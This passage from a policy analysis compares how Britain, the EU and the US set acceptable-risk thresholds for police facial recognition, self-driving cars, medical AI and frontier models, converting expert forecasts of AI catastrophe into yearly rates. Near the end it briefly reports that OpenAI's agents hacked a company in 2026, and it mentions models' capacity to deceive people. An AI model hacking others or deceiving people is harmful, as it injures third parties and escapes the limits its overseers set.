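The frontier laws count as harms only deaths or serious injuries on a mass scale and very large property losses. Under the rules for cars and medical devices, an injury to one person is enough to count. Separate state laws cover discrimination and misuse of personal data. The Center for Data Innovation notes that these laws apply to how people use a system rather than how a company builds it.

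American regulators often choose an existing product as the baseline. The FDA compares a new device with an older one, and NHTSA compared Zoox's vehicle with one that has ordinary controls. The proposed truck standard would compare software with human drivers. SB 53 requires companies to ignore whether rival models already provide the same information, but it names no baseline for the total risk.

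The rules define how much risk is allowed with words such as "unreasonable", "unfair" and "substantially equivalent". They use numbers mainly for single products, such as the eye-disease system, or to determine when paperwork is required.

The FTC, NHTSA and the FDA each decide what these words mean in their own sector, subject to review by the courts. Frontier developers write their own limits, and the state can hold them to those limits.

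A medical device maker normally has to satisfy the FDA before it can sell a device. A carmaker certifies its own vehicles, and NHTSA has to show a defect before it can force a recall. California also requires driverless car companies to get a permit before operating on its public roads. A frontier AI developer has to publish its risk assessment by the day it releases a model, but no regulator has to approve the assessment.

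## How far apart the thresholds are on one scale

Of the British, EU and US rules on AI described so far, only the EU's rules for automated vehicles suggest an acceptable death rate, giving one death in 10 million hours as an example. Britain has no such figure for any of the four kinds of AI. The table shows Britain's answers to the five questions, using its planned rules for self-driving cars.

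| Question | Police facial recognition | Self-driving cars | Medical AI | General-purpose models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which harm counts? | False alerts, their spread between groups, and intrusion on privacy | Deaths, injuries and traffic infractions | Injury to patients, including from missed diagnoses | Whatever each company lists, mainly catastrophes |
| Against what baseline? | None fixed | A careful and competent driver, and roads without these cars | The benefit to the patient | Each company chooses |
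| How much is allowed? | No stated limit on errors | As much as such a driver would cause | Whatever the benefits outweigh | No legal limit |
| Who decides? | Each police force, subject to the courts | Parliament, then the Transport Secretary | The maker, then an approved body for riskier devices | The company |
| Who must prove it, and when? | Police must look into bias, but need no approval before use | The company, before sale and during use | The maker, before sale | Nobody |

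In all four cases, the organisation that wants to use or sell the system makes the first judgement about its risk. None of the rules limits how much worse a system may perform for one ethnic group than for another. The rules differ most in the proof they require. A carmaker has to convince an official before the first sale, while the developer of a model that might contribute to thousands of deaths in one event does not have to convince anyone.

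The other two governments divide up the sectors in much the same way, though they are stricter in places.

| How much is allowed? | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live police facial recognition | No stated limit on errors | No use outside three purposes, and no limit on errors | No federal limit on errors |
| Self-driving cars | The risk from a careful and competent driver | The risk from manual driving, with 10⁻⁷ deaths an hour as an example | No "unreasonable risk", which the regulator judges after sale |
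| Medical AI | Risks that the benefits outweigh | The same, with outside assessment of more software | For most devices, as safe and effective as an earlier one |
| General-purpose models | The company's own voluntary limit | The company's own limit, which it must justify to a regulator | No federal limit, but some states hold large developers to their own published policies |

### Road deaths per hour

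The EU's vehicle figure is in deaths per hour and British statistics are in deaths per mile, so comparing the two requires an average speed. TRL (2026), a transport research organisation, reports the official total of 1,538 deaths on Britain's roads in 2025. The Department for Transport's *Road traffic estimates in Great Britain, 2025* puts motor traffic at 342.6 billion miles. The comparison here assumes that this traffic averaged 30 mph.

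1. Deaths per mile: 1,538 ÷ 342.6 billion = 4.49 × 10⁻⁹, or one death per 223 million miles.
2. Hours driven: 342.6 billion ÷ 30 = 11.42 billion.
3. Deaths per hour: 1,538 ÷ 11.42 billion = 1.35 × 10⁻⁷, or one death per 7.4 million hours.

Ordinary British traffic therefore kills about 35% more people per hour than the EU's example would allow. This result depends heavily on the assumed speed. At 20 mph the British rate would be 0.90 × 10⁻⁷, slightly below the EU's figure, and at 40 mph it would be 1.80 × 10⁻⁷. The choice of year matters much less. The Department for Transport's *Reported road casualties Great Britain, annual report* gives 4.7 deaths per billion miles for 2024, or 1.41 × 10⁻⁷ per hour at 30 mph.

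If every vehicle in Britain only just met the EU's figure and people spent as much time on the road as they do now, about 1,140 people would die each year, roughly 400 fewer than in 2025. Britain's own standard would be stricter than the EU's figure if careful and competent drivers cause at least 26% fewer deaths per hour than the average driver. That seems quite likely, although nobody has measured it.

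A limit per hour is also easier for slow vehicles to meet. A shuttle that averaged 15 mph and just met the EU's figure would cause 6.7 deaths per billion miles, about 50% more than British traffic does now. A car averaging 60 mph would have to stay below 1.7 deaths per billion miles to meet the same figure.

A traveller's hourly risk is about the same at the limits for aircraft and vehicles, even though aviation's limit of one in a billion per flight-hour is a hundred times lower than the EU's figure for vehicles. The objective for all of an aircraft's systems together is 10⁻⁷ accidents per hour, which is also each passenger's risk if every such accident kills everyone on board. Someone in a car that just meets the EU's figure has at most the same risk, because the figure also covers pedestrians and other people outside the car. However, the aviation figure covers only system failures, while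 the vehicle figure covers deaths from any cause. If the aircraft flew at 500 mph and the car averaged 30 mph, the aircraft would be about 17 times safer per mile.

### The 50-death criterion and a frontier model

HSE regards an accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above one in 5,000 per year. No regulator applies this limit to AI, but forecasters have recently estimated the chance of an AI event of about that size.

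The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports a survey of its standing panel conducted between 19 May and 10 June. The survey asked AI experts, members of the public and "superforecasters" how likely it was that AI would drive an event causing at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage before the end of 2050. Most of the superforecasters qualified by ranking in the top 2% for accuracy in a forecasting tournament run by an American intelligence agency, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025).

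We can calculate a yearly rate from these answers if we assume that the danger is constant over the 24.5 years from mid-2026. If p is the chance of at least one event, the yearly rate is −ln(1 − p) ÷ 24.5, where ln is the natural logarithm. For the median expert this is −ln(0.38) ÷ 24.5 = 0.0395, or about one event every 25 years.

| Group | Median chance by the end of 2050 | Yearly rate | Multiple of one in 5,000 |
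|---|---|---|---|
| AI experts | 62% | 1 in 25 | About 200 |
| Superforecasters | 70% | 1 in 20 | About 250 |
| General public | 35% | 1 in 57 | About 90 |

The danger may not be constant, but the panel's views on timing give a similar result for the near future. If such an event happens, the experts put the chance that it comes by 2031 at one in four. Multiplying that by their 62% gives about 16% over roughly five years, or 3% to 4% a year.

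These multiples greatly overstate how far any one company might be from the limit, because the forecasts cover all AI everywhere. The panel most often expected such an event to come from cyberattacks or from errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, followed by military systems. Some of these events would not involve a frontier model. An event could also qualify by causing financial damage without killing anyone.

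HSE's criterion, by contrast, covers a "single major industrial activity", such as all the chemical plant one company controls on one site, or a cross-country pipeline. It does not limit the combined risk from all sites. A thousand chemical sites, each at the limit, would together have an accident killing 50 or more people about every five years.

The nearest equivalent in AI is probably everything that one developer does with its frontier models. Suppose all frontier models together account for a quarter of the risk, and eight developers share that quarter equally. Eight is the upper end of the Brookings estimate of how many companies California's law mainly covers. Each developer then accounts for 1/32 of the total, which reduces the risk from one in 25 to one in 800, about six times the limit. The next table shows what happens if the experts are wrong by factors of ten.

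| Yearly rate of events from all AI | All AI, as a multiple of the limit | One developer, as a multiple of the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2.5 | 2,000 | 63 |
| 1 in 25 (the experts' median) | 200 | 6 |
| 1 in 250 | 20 | 0.6 |
| 1 in 2,500 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 1 in 25,000 | 0.2 | 0.006 |

If the experts overestimate the danger tenfold, the average developer would be within the limit. The quarter and the eight are also guesses, and doubling the quarter or halving the eight would double the result.

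Even a chemical company above the limit might not face immediate enforcement. HSE's *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers major chemical hazards, describes a policy of not enforcing risk reduction where the risk is purely societal, as when a plant's neighbours each face a small risk but could all die in the same accident. Under this policy, companies should look for improvements at low or reasonable cost and make them voluntarily. In that respect, such a plant's position is closer to a frontier developer's than the numerical limit suggests.

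### Forecasts of larger disasters

The criterion also sets the same limit for 50 deaths as for 50 million. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years. If AI progress is slow, the median expert puts the chance at 0.08% by 2030, or about one in 5,600 a year. HSE would just tolerate an accident killing 50 people at one site at almost exactly that frequency. If progress is rapid, the median is 1% by 2030, or about one in 450 a year.

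A limit for a disaster of this size would presumably be much stricter. If the tolerable frequency fell in proportion to the number of deaths, the limit for 800 million deaths would be one in 80 billion a year. Nobody could show that any technology met that limit, so it is more useful to compare with the unscaled criterion.

Another survey, *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), gives higher estimates. It questioned 272 experts from 37 countries in three rounds, showing them one another's anonymous answers between rounds. The experts estimated the chance that, by 2030, each of 24 AI risks would cause catastrophic harm, such as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or comparable damage to things like democracy. They put the chance at 10% or more for 18 of the risks. For dangerous capabilities, which include a model's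 ability to deceive people or help develop weapons, the average estimate was 21.5% (95% confidence interval 16.9% to 26.4%). Assuming practical, cost-effective precautions, the average was 12%.

These percentages can't go straight into the 50-death calculation because the experts were estimating harm over five years, which need not come from one event or involve any deaths. Saeri and colleagues had to raise their financial limit from $10 billion to $100 billion because some risks already caused more than $10 billion of damage a year. Their experts specialise in AI risk, and some volunteered for the survey, so they may worry more than most people in the field. Each expert rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk received between 34 and 163 answers.

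People disagree much more about the worst outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk* describes an exercise with 22 participants. The concerned group gave a 20% chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, and the sceptical group, mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12%, a difference of a factor of 167. For the smaller event in the 2026 survey, superforecasters were slightly more pessimistic than experts, and even the public's yearly rate was within a factor of three of theirs. A threshold set at 50 deaths would be easier to apply than one set at human extinction, because people who disagree about extinction can still roughly agree on how likely the smaller event is.

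### The price of a false alert

Deaths per hour and deaths per year measure the same harm, but a wrongful police stop has to be converted before it can go on the same scale. One way to convert it is by time lost. Shaun Thompson says officers detained him for 30 minutes after a false match. If someone who dies in a crash loses 40 years of life, that is about 350,000 hours, or 700,000 such stops. The Metropolitan Police's ten false alerts in the year to September 2025 would then equal 1/70,000 of a death. The 500 or so that its minimum match setting might allow would equal 1/1,400 of a death.

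On this measure, police could make fifty times as many mistakes and it would hardly matter, which is hard to believe. The calculation treats being held by police as no worse than half an hour in a queue. Multiplying the harm by 100 to account for fear and humiliation might be fairer, but so might multiplying it by 1,000, and the method gives no way to choose between them.

The single scale fails completely for the three million faces that the force scanned, because the total depends almost entirely on how much harm is assigned to being scanned without consequence. If each correct scan does as much harm as one lost second, the scans add up to 833 hours, compared with five hours for the ten stops. Someone who sees no harm in such a scan would count it as zero, while a civil liberties group might object to assigning it any number at all. The total also doesn't show who loses the hours, and eight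 of the ten false alerts involved Black people.

Researchers have the same difficulty with larger harms. Saeri and colleagues used one five-level scale for ten kinds of harm, including deaths, financial loss, privacy and civil rights. They accept that the levels may not match across harms, and suggest that a permanent authoritarian takeover might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to one million. Definitions also differ widely in how they equate deaths with money. Saeri and colleagues' catastrophic level starts at a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The Forecasting Research Institute's threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion implies $2 billion per death. California's law sets its threshold at 50 deaths or serious injuries or $1 billion, which implies $20 million per death or serious injury. These definitions were not meant to put a price on life,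 but anyone who used them to convert money into deaths could get answers that differed by a factor of 20,000.

A missed diagnosis is easier to convert into a risk of death, because some missed cancers are fatal. The invented skin cancer tool in the section on medical AI added 17 missed cancers among 10,000 patients. If one in ten of those led to a death, each patient's added risk would be about one in 5,900, above the limit of one in 10,000 per year that HSE uses for the public. But HSE's limit is for risks imposed on people for the benefit of society, whereas these patients might gain from faster treatment. If shorter waits saved three lives among the same 10,000 patients, the tool would reduce deaths overall but still appear to exceed the limit.

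### Strictness, units and missing thresholds

Some gaps between thresholds are real differences in strictness. The EU is stricter than Britain on live police scanning and on diagnostic software, and a careful and competent driver is a higher standard than an average driver.

Other differences come only from the units. For a traveller, the hundredfold difference between aviation's best-known figure and the EU's figure for vehicles disappears once both cover the whole vehicle. The rates that convert well are surprisingly close. For speeds between 20 and 40 mph, the British driving rate is within a factor of two of the EU's example.

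The largest gap is between sectors with a threshold and sectors without one. Özcan's *Establishing AI risk thresholds* compares AI with nuclear energy, food, pharmaceuticals and aviation. Government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk in those industries, while AI companies mainly govern themselves. British law sets no limit on false alerts from police cameras or on the risk from a frontier model, so there is no number to compare with the rule for cars. Police forces and developers may still be very careful in practice.

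The EU's vehicle rules fall in between, since they suggest a figure but let manufacturers choose their own criteria. The European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to this in the draft rules and wanted the authorities to set acceptable safety levels. California's 50-person figure can also mislead, because it matches the number in HSE's criterion but only triggers duties to assess and disclose.

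### The objection that the estimates are too uncertain

The main objection to the frontier calculation is that it compares guesses with accident statistics. Chance alone would change a yearly total of 1,538 road deaths by only about 5% either way, while informed people's estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe differ by a factor of more than 100. Koessler and colleagues called estimates of AI risk "highly unreliable" in 2024.

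This objection is correct about roads but less so about the 50-death criterion. Regulators have always compared that criterion with estimates, because nobody could observe a chemical site for 5,000 years to measure how often an accident there kills 50 people. Engineers estimate this rate from the failure rates of parts such as valves and from models of how an accident would spread. They have records of valve failures, but there is much less evidence about the steps that might lead to an AI catastrophe.

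Nuclear regulators faced a similar objection decades ago. According to HSE's document on nuclear power, many experts considered the risks too uncertain to quantify and too difficult for most people to grasp. HSE published its figures anyway because it believed the public should have an accurate account of industrial risks.

When the evidence is too poor for a normal assessment, HSE's policy is to take precautions if there is good reason to believe that serious harm might occur, even if it is unlikely. A plausible account of how the harm would happen can be reason enough, and HSE does not treat a lack of evidence of risk as evidence that there is none. Assessors construct credible scenarios, from the most likely bad case to the worst possible one, and plan for those. HSE moves towards stricter measures as uncertainty grows, especially if the harm would be irreversible.

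This policy also has drawbacks. HSE acknowledges that fixed limits can lead regulators to plan for unrealistic worst cases, which overestimates the risk and makes safety needlessly expensive. Regulating every frontier model as if the most pessimistic forecast were true would probably stop a lot of useful work.

The estimates are too weak to show whether any particular developer exceeds the 50-death limit, since an error of a factor of six would reverse the result. The exact limit therefore matters less than who has to produce better evidence. A chemical company has to produce it for its own site, while in Britain a frontier developer does not.

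## What explains the differences

British governments treated comparable dangers very differently long before AI. In *The Government of Risk* (2001), Hood, Rothstein and Baldwin asked why one state controls some risks aggressively and others only modestly. They compared nine British systems of risk control, listed in Regulatory Frontlines' *Brief book review*. Four covered cancer from radon (a natural radioactive gas that seeps out of the ground) or benzene (a chemical in vehicle exhaust), each at work and elsewhere. The other five covered dangerous dogs, released paedophiles, accidents on local roads, and pesticide residues in food and in drinking water.

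*The Government of Risk* looks separately at how officials in each of nine regulatory systems gathered information, set standards and changed people's behaviour, since a strict standard achieves little if nobody checks it. It traces the differences between systems to market failure, public opinion, and organised interests inside and outside the state, and adds a fourth influence, officials' wish to avoid blame. None of the systems involved AI, but each of these four explanations yields a prediction about AI.

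### Twelve cases to test

AI thresholds differ too much in form to rank, but it is easy to compare whether they require an organisation to get outside approval before it first uses or sells a system. This table includes Britain's planned law on self-driving cars and excludes American state laws.

| Must an outsider agree first? | Britain | European Union | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Live police facial recognition | No | Yes | No |
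| Self-driving cars | Yes | Yes | No |
| Diagnostic AI | Yes, except in Class I | Yes | Yes, for most products |
| Frontier models | No | No | No |

Six of the twelve answers are yes, so giving the same answer every time would get six right, and a useful explanation has to predict more than six correctly.

### Market failure

The simplest theory is that the state does only what the market and the courts can't. On this view, people can usually avoid a risk they know about, or sue whoever harms them. Where learning about a risk or avoiding it is too difficult or expensive, the state does just enough to correct the failure. *Explaining risk regulation regimes* (Hood, Rothstein and colleagues, 1999) calls this the "minimal feasible response" and tests it on dogs outside the home, radon at home, outdoor benzene and pesticide residues. A companion paper, *Where risk society meets the regulatory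 state* (1999), treats market failure as a null hypothesis, a default explanation used to see how much is left for other theories to explain.

They had a lot left to explain. Only the rules on dogs fitted, and not completely. Some of the other rules were stricter than the theory predicted and some were weaker. Facts in a later article, *Risk regulation under pressure* (Hood and Rothstein, 2001), suggest which were which:

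- **Dogs:** People can see a dog coming, and the rules were light. Outside Northern Ireland, owners had to register only four types, and nobody had to collect figures on attacks.
- **Radon at home:** Nobody can see or smell radon, so buyers can't judge a house for themselves. Yet sellers had no duty to test, and the government published radon levels only by area. This looks weaker than the theory predicts.
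- **Benzene:** Nobody can opt out of breathing the air in the street, but officials collected little or no information on benzene levels until the 1990s, some twenty years after scientists had identified it as a carcinogen. This also looks too weak.
- **Pesticides in water:** A European law of 1980 limited them to 0.1 parts per billion, in effect zero, though the British government's scientific advice was that most breaches were harmless. Water companies spent about £2 billion on compliance and passed the cost on to customers. This looks too strict.

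The theory predicts that AI will need outside approval in every sector. Passers-by can't check a police camera's error rate, pedestrians can't choose which cars they meet, and patients can't tell how often a diagnostic tool misses cancer. The theory predicts the strictest rules for frontier models, where market failure is worst, but that sector has the weakest rules. The victims of an engineered disease may never have used the model that helped to make it, and no company could pay compensation for a million deaths.

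### Public opinion and dread

Perhaps governments respond to what frightens people. In the late 1970s, the psychologist Paul Slovic and colleagues studied what makes a risk frightening. For *Rating the Risks*, they asked American students, members of the League of Women Voters, members of a business and professional club, and experts on risk to rate the risk of 30 activities and technologies. Participants ranked them, gave the least risky a score of 10, and scored the rest in proportion, so a score of 200 meant twenty times as risky as the lowest.

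The experts' risk scores closely followed the number of people each activity kills in a year, while other people's scores followed it only moderately. The students and the League members ranked nuclear power as the riskiest activity, but the experts considered it much less risky. One reason was the possibility of disaster. When asked about deaths in an especially bad year for nuclear power, almost 40% of respondents gave answers that came to more than 10,000. An official study of reactor safety had estimated that the worst credible accident would cause 3,300 prompt deaths and had about a one in two million chance of happening in any year.

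Participants also rated each activity on nine qualities, such as whether people run the risk voluntarily, how familiar it is and how much they dread it. They rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable quality. Two underlying factors, roughly how unfamiliar a risk is and how dreadful, could represent all nine qualities. Ratings of dread and deadliness, together with people's own estimates of deaths in normal and disastrous years, predicted the League members' and students' scores almost perfectly. The experts' scores were unrelated to any of the nine qualities. Slovic's *Perception of risk* (1987) argues that regulators need to understand such reactions, because well-intended policies may otherwise fail.

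Governments have regulated AI in almost the opposite way from what dread alone would predict. Frontier models weren't among the risks rated in the 1970s studies, but they have much in common with nuclear power as participants saw it. The models are unfamiliar, people can't opt out of the danger, and the worst outcomes are catastrophic. Dread alone would therefore lead to very strict rules for them. It would also lead to fairly strict rules for self-driving cars, because cars are deadly and the software is new, and lighter rules for medical AI, because participants worried less about surgery and X-rays than the experts did.

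The public may not yet dread AI as it dreaded nuclear power. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey, the public thought a major AI disaster much less likely than experts did, whereas with nuclear power the public was more worried than experts. Although this result concerns likelihood rather than dread, it gives little sign of overwhelming public pressure.

Public opinion explains individual rules better than it explains the overall pattern. The EU's ban on live scanning responds to people's fear of being watched, and its 2026 bans on sexual deepfakes cover an obviously upsetting harm. *Reforming Risk Regulation* (2016) argues that when elected politicians design risk regulation programmes, they care most about responding to citizens, and so create institutions prone to inconsistency. On this view, a single standard across sectors is unlikely because each rule responds to a different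 public worry.

### Organised interests

Rules may be weakest where the organisations they would burden lobby hardest. The best evidence for this in these cases comes from inside the state. Police forces complained when a higher match setting on the Police National Database gave them fewer leads, and police chiefs lowered it again the following month. The people exposed to more false matches had no part in that decision and did not know about it.

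But carmakers and device makers are also large and well organised, and both need outside approval in Britain and the EU. Industries also don't always want weak rules. Demeritt, Rothstein and colleagues (2015) note in *Mobilizing risk* that strict food law helps large manufacturers, which can absorb the costs more easily than smaller competitors. If lobbying can produce either strict or weak rules, we can't use it to predict which a sector will get unless we know in advance what each group wants.

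Demeritt and colleagues offer a more useful version, in which what matters is whether a few groups can bargain for everyone affected. In workplace safety, unions and employers can agree how much risk is worth how much money. Food has too many competing interests, and nobody has the standing to accept a risk for everyone who eats. This explanation fits frontier models quite well, since no organisation represents everyone an engineered disease might kill. Parliament could decide for the British public, as it did with the standard for self-driving cars, but nobody can speak for all the people abroad who would share the risk.

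### Avoiding blame

An official can expect blame when a dangerous product they approved kills someone, but if they instead required the company to have a procedure, they can say the company didn't follow it. Hood and Rothstein studied how organisations reacted when the public demanded more openness about risk, and found many responses of this sort. Police and probation services adopted checklists for released offenders, partly so that they could defend themselves if one offended again. Central government made local councils responsible for assessing air quality, and a council that missed the benzene target could defend itself by having an action plan. Hood and Rothstein call their conclusions tentative, since only three of the six systems they examined had come under strong pressure to be more open.

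Delay was also common. In 1997 Britain set a benzene target for 2004, and officials expected better engines and fuels to meet it by then with little difficulty. The Home Office seems to be doing something similar by waiting for less biased software for the Police National Database, which spares ministers from choosing between reducing bias and keeping investigative leads.

Blame avoidance explains very well why governments rarely state an acceptable risk as a number. Any official who announces an acceptable number of deaths will have to defend it to the relatives of the dead. The EU did give an acceptable death rate for vehicles, but only in a non-binding footnote. California's law on frontier models also suits officials who want to avoid blame, because each company sets its own limit and the state only checks that the company follows it.

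The theory explains approval less well. An official who authorises a self-driving car takes on the kind of blame that officials are supposed to avoid, yet Britain has given the Transport Secretary that job. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE) also published figures for tolerable deaths, which seems odd for a blame-avoiding agency. Demeritt and colleagues suggest that a body that both makes and enforces rules will be blamed for accidents anyway, so it gains from saying in advance that it can't prevent all of them. In food safety, by contrast, several bodies share the work, and each can blame another.

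### Inherited law

Older law explains the contrast between Britain and the United States on cars, which none of the explanations so far does. Britain and the EU already required an authority to approve each type of vehicle, while American carmakers certified their own. All three governments already reviewed medical devices before sale, and none had a body that approved police cameras or AI models. The assumption that each government carried on as before is correct in eleven of the twelve cases. The exception is the EU's restrictions on live police scanning.

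Old legal rules can outlast the institutions responsible for them. British law has prohibited the sale of food that is "injurious to health" since 1872, without the allowance for cost that workplace law makes. In the 1990s BSE, or mad cow disease, discredited the ministry responsible for food. The government abolished the ministry and set up a new agency on the advice of a report that used HSE as its model. However, the government copied only parts of HSE's structure and kept the legal duty from 1872. Its 2026 plans for facial recognition are somewhat similar, since they would create a new oversight body but set no limit on errors.

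Workplace law shows that governments can also change course. By the 1960s it had become a mass of detailed rules, under which even a museum's powered saw needed several guards. Lord Robens, who ran the nationalised coal industry, reviewed the system and proposed a general principle from mining law. In 1949, after a roadway collapsed and killed a miner, the Court of Appeal had ruled that shoring up every roadway would be unreasonably expensive. Parliament extended this reasoning to all workplaces in 1974, and HSE's test of "gross disproportion" comes from that ruling.

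Two comparisons within sectors strengthen the case that inherited law explains the differences. A general chatbot and a specialised skin cancer tool can do the same harm by giving the same wrong advice, and the human alternative to both is the same, but only the specialised tool clearly falls under medical device law. Zoox needed a federal exemption for a car without a steering wheel, but would not have needed one to put its driving software in an ordinary car.

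Attributing the differences to inherited law only moves the question back in time, because someone once had to decide that medical devices needed approval and police equipment did not. The food law of 1872 followed public outrage at practices such as thinning flour with white lead, so today's inherited law may reflect the public opinion of an earlier century. Inheritance also can't explain why the EU banned most live police scanning, or why it wrote new duties for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared.

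### Whether a person already does the job

Regulators may find it easier to set a standard where they can compare a machine with a person. Self-driving cars are the clearest example, because the law already expected human drivers to be careful and competent. General-purpose chatbots are harder to compare, because no person has the job of answering any question from millions of people at once.

Medicine and policing fit this explanation less well. Doctors read scans and police officers look for wanted people in crowds, but British law doesn't require diagnostic tools or police cameras to do these tasks as well as people do. Being able to compare a system with a human seems to make a human standard possible, but not necessarily likely.

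Some safety specialists also reject the comparison with human drivers and other human operators. Khlaaf and West (2025) argue in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* that average human performance is a poor measure of whether AI is safe enough, because AI fails in ways that are hard to predict and unlike human failures. A Cruise robotaxi failed in this way when it dragged a pedestrian.

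### Whether the state is the user

Governments might regulate themselves less strictly than they regulate companies. British drinking water is close to an experiment on this. Before 1989, state-owned suppliers ignored the European limit on pesticides, and ministers had formally advised them that they need not meet it if they met looser limits set by the government. The government then privatised water supply in England and Wales. It no longer had a reason to hide breaches, and new rules required companies to test their water and publish the results. The companies now generally meet the limit. The European limit stayed the same throughout, but privatisation also brought new regulators.

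Facial recognition follows the same pattern in Britain, where police forces choose their own match settings, and in the United States, where shops such as Rite Aid face a stricter regulator than immigration officers do. Even the EU's restrictions partly fit. The European Parliament, which runs no police force, wanted a complete ban, but the member governments, which do run police forces, insisted on exceptions.

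San Francisco is a counterexample, because the city barred its own police from using the technology. The explanation also does not account for frontier models, which need no outside approval even though private companies build them.

### Whether anyone can name the victims

Radon kills far more people than dogs do, but nobody can identify its individual victims. *Neglected Risk Regulation* (Rothstein, 2002) reports that Britain's radiation advisers estimated that radon caused or aggravated about 2,500 lung cancers a year, perhaps 250 of them through exposure at work. The number of deaths from workplace accidents was similar to this workplace figure. Yet seventeen years after the first regulations, fewer than 10,000 of 110,000 workplaces had tested for the gas.

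The obstacle to tackling radon in workplaces was that inspectors couldn't see it, and thought employers less at fault for a natural hazard than for one they had created. A senior HSE official told Rothstein that there was "not a lot of kudos in pushing radon". Cost was not the obstacle. A test cost about £160, so testing the other 100,000 workplaces would have cost £16 million. Even if all of them had needed repairs, at an average of £1,500, the total would have been £166 million, a twelfth of what water companies spent on pesticides.

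The dog and radon cases suggest that identifying victims matters more than counting them. Officials had an estimate of radon deaths but could not name the victims. Most of the country had no official figures on dog attacks, but newspapers could interview the victims, and Parliament passed a special law in 1991.

Governments often respond to AI in the same way, acting when there is an identifiable victim. An injury to one pedestrian led to the suspension of Cruise's permits. The possible victims of a frontier model, like those of radon, are mostly statistical. But when OpenAI's agents hacked a company in the summer of 2026, the victim was identifiable, and the EU sent formal questions. Medical AI is the exception, because all three governments require outside approval for most diagnostic tools even though the victims of a missed diagnosis are hard to identify.

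### Economic and military competition

A government that fears falling behind its rivals may decide not to slow its companies down. Khlaaf and West of the AI Now Institute, a research organisation, make this argument mainly about American military and security uses of AI. They contrast AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the atomic bomb, later proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about one death per 10,000 people a year, the same figure HSE adopted for the public. Starr thought that in a democracy, technical experts should estimate a risk and society should decide whether to accept it.

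Khlaaf and West argue that governments never decided how much AI risk to accept, so companies and AI safety organisations decided for them. These groups justified lower standards by pointing to a race with China and to speculative threats to human survival. Familiar terms also lost their meaning. A safety case, for example, is supposed to show that a system meets an existing limit, but AI companies write safety cases when no such limit exists.

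There are good objections to parts of this argument. Some people who work on AI safety want what Khlaaf and West want. Koessler and colleagues consider regulators the most legitimate choice to set limits, and Stelling and colleagues ask companies to state their risk tolerance in numbers. The hack by OpenAI's agents has also made it harder to call dangerous capabilities speculative. And Starr worked during a real nuclear arms race, so a race can't by itself prevent a country from setting limits.

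The British government does cite competition as a reason. Jonathan Reynolds, the Business Secretary, rejected compulsory testing partly because Britain might lose access to models it needs for its defence. This is more a fear of being left behind than a wish to lead, but the effect on the rules is similar. Haines's *Regulation and risk* describes governments as having to keep the economy growing while reassuring citizens that they are safe. A government that warns the G20 about AI but declines to legislate at home may be trying to do both.

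Competition does not always stop governments from requiring approval, however. Britain refused to set a higher standard for self-driving cars partly because of the burden on manufacturers, but it kept the requirement for approval. Competition seems to limit how strict the rules can be where an approval system already exists, and to discourage governments from creating a new system.

### Which combination fits best

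The next table reduces each explanation to its plainest prediction about outside approval and counts how many of the twelve cases it gets right.

| Explanation | Where it predicts outside approval | Correct out of 12 |
|---|---|---|
| Inherited law | Wherever such approval existed before AI | 11 |
| A human baseline | Everywhere except frontier models | 9 |
| Identifiable victims | Everywhere except frontier models | 9 |
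| Competition | Everywhere except frontier models | 9 |
| The state as user | Everywhere except police facial recognition | 7 |
| Market failure | Everywhere | 6 |
| Organised interests | Nowhere | 6 |
| Avoiding blame | Nowhere | 6 |
| Dread | Self-driving cars and frontier models | 4 |

Inherited law probably explains more of the differences than any other factor. Governments mostly apply their existing approval systems to AI, and where they had none, they have usually not created one. This is partly because police forces resist limits on their own tools and ministers worry about driving frontier developers away. Blame avoidance also helps explain why the rules so rarely contain a number, whoever enforces them.

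The scores make this look more certain than it is. The cases are not independent, because Britain took its device law from the EU, and British and EU vehicle rules both draw on United Nations work. If they were independent, random guessing would get eleven or more right only about once in 315 attempts. The cases also cover only four sectors, and with nine explanations to choose from, it is easy to find a good fit after seeing the answers. A different test would also change the ranking. If the question were whether the law makes a developer assess its model's risks before release, the EU's answer for frontier models would change to yes, and the inherited law explanation would lose a point.

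Three explanations have the same score because they make the same predictions. Frontier models have no human equivalent, few identifiable victims and the fiercest international competition, so we can't tell from these cases which of the three matters. Legal culture and the political system can't explain why Britain treats cars and frontier models differently because, as Demeritt and colleagues point out, two sectors in the same country share both.

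Records of how officials reached their decisions would be better evidence than more comparisons of this kind. Internal documents showed why police chiefs lowered the match setting in 2024, and without them an outsider could easily have attributed the change to technical reasons. No comparable records are public for the decision to leave frontier models to voluntary limits, so the evidence that competition played a role comes largely from what ministers say in interviews.

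## Whether the differences can be defended

Inherited law may explain why a British carmaker needs approval and a frontier developer does not, but it does not justify keeping the difference. The argument for more equal treatment is that a death is equally bad whether a car, a missed cancer or an engineered disease causes it, and that money, skilled staff and ministers' attention are limited. If a government spends heavily on preventing one kind of death while cheaper ways of preventing another go unused, more people die than need to. The American senator Fred Thompson said in *Comments by Chairman Fred Thompson (R-TN) at the Business Meeting* (2001) that it made no sense to buy a little protection in one place when the same money could buy more in another.

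### The study of 500 life-saving measures

The best-known evidence comes from the United States. Tammy Tengs, a graduate student working under John Graham at Harvard, and several colleagues collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths. These ranged from vaccinations and advice on smoking to aircraft safety and limits on benzene. The researchers revised the published estimates to fit common definitions, then divided each measure's net cost by the years of life it saved. *Five-hundred life-saving interventions and their cost-effectiveness* (1995) gives these medians:

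| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medicine | $19,000 |
| Preventing fatal injuries | $48,000 |
| Controlling toxins | $2,800,000 |
| All measures | $42,000 |

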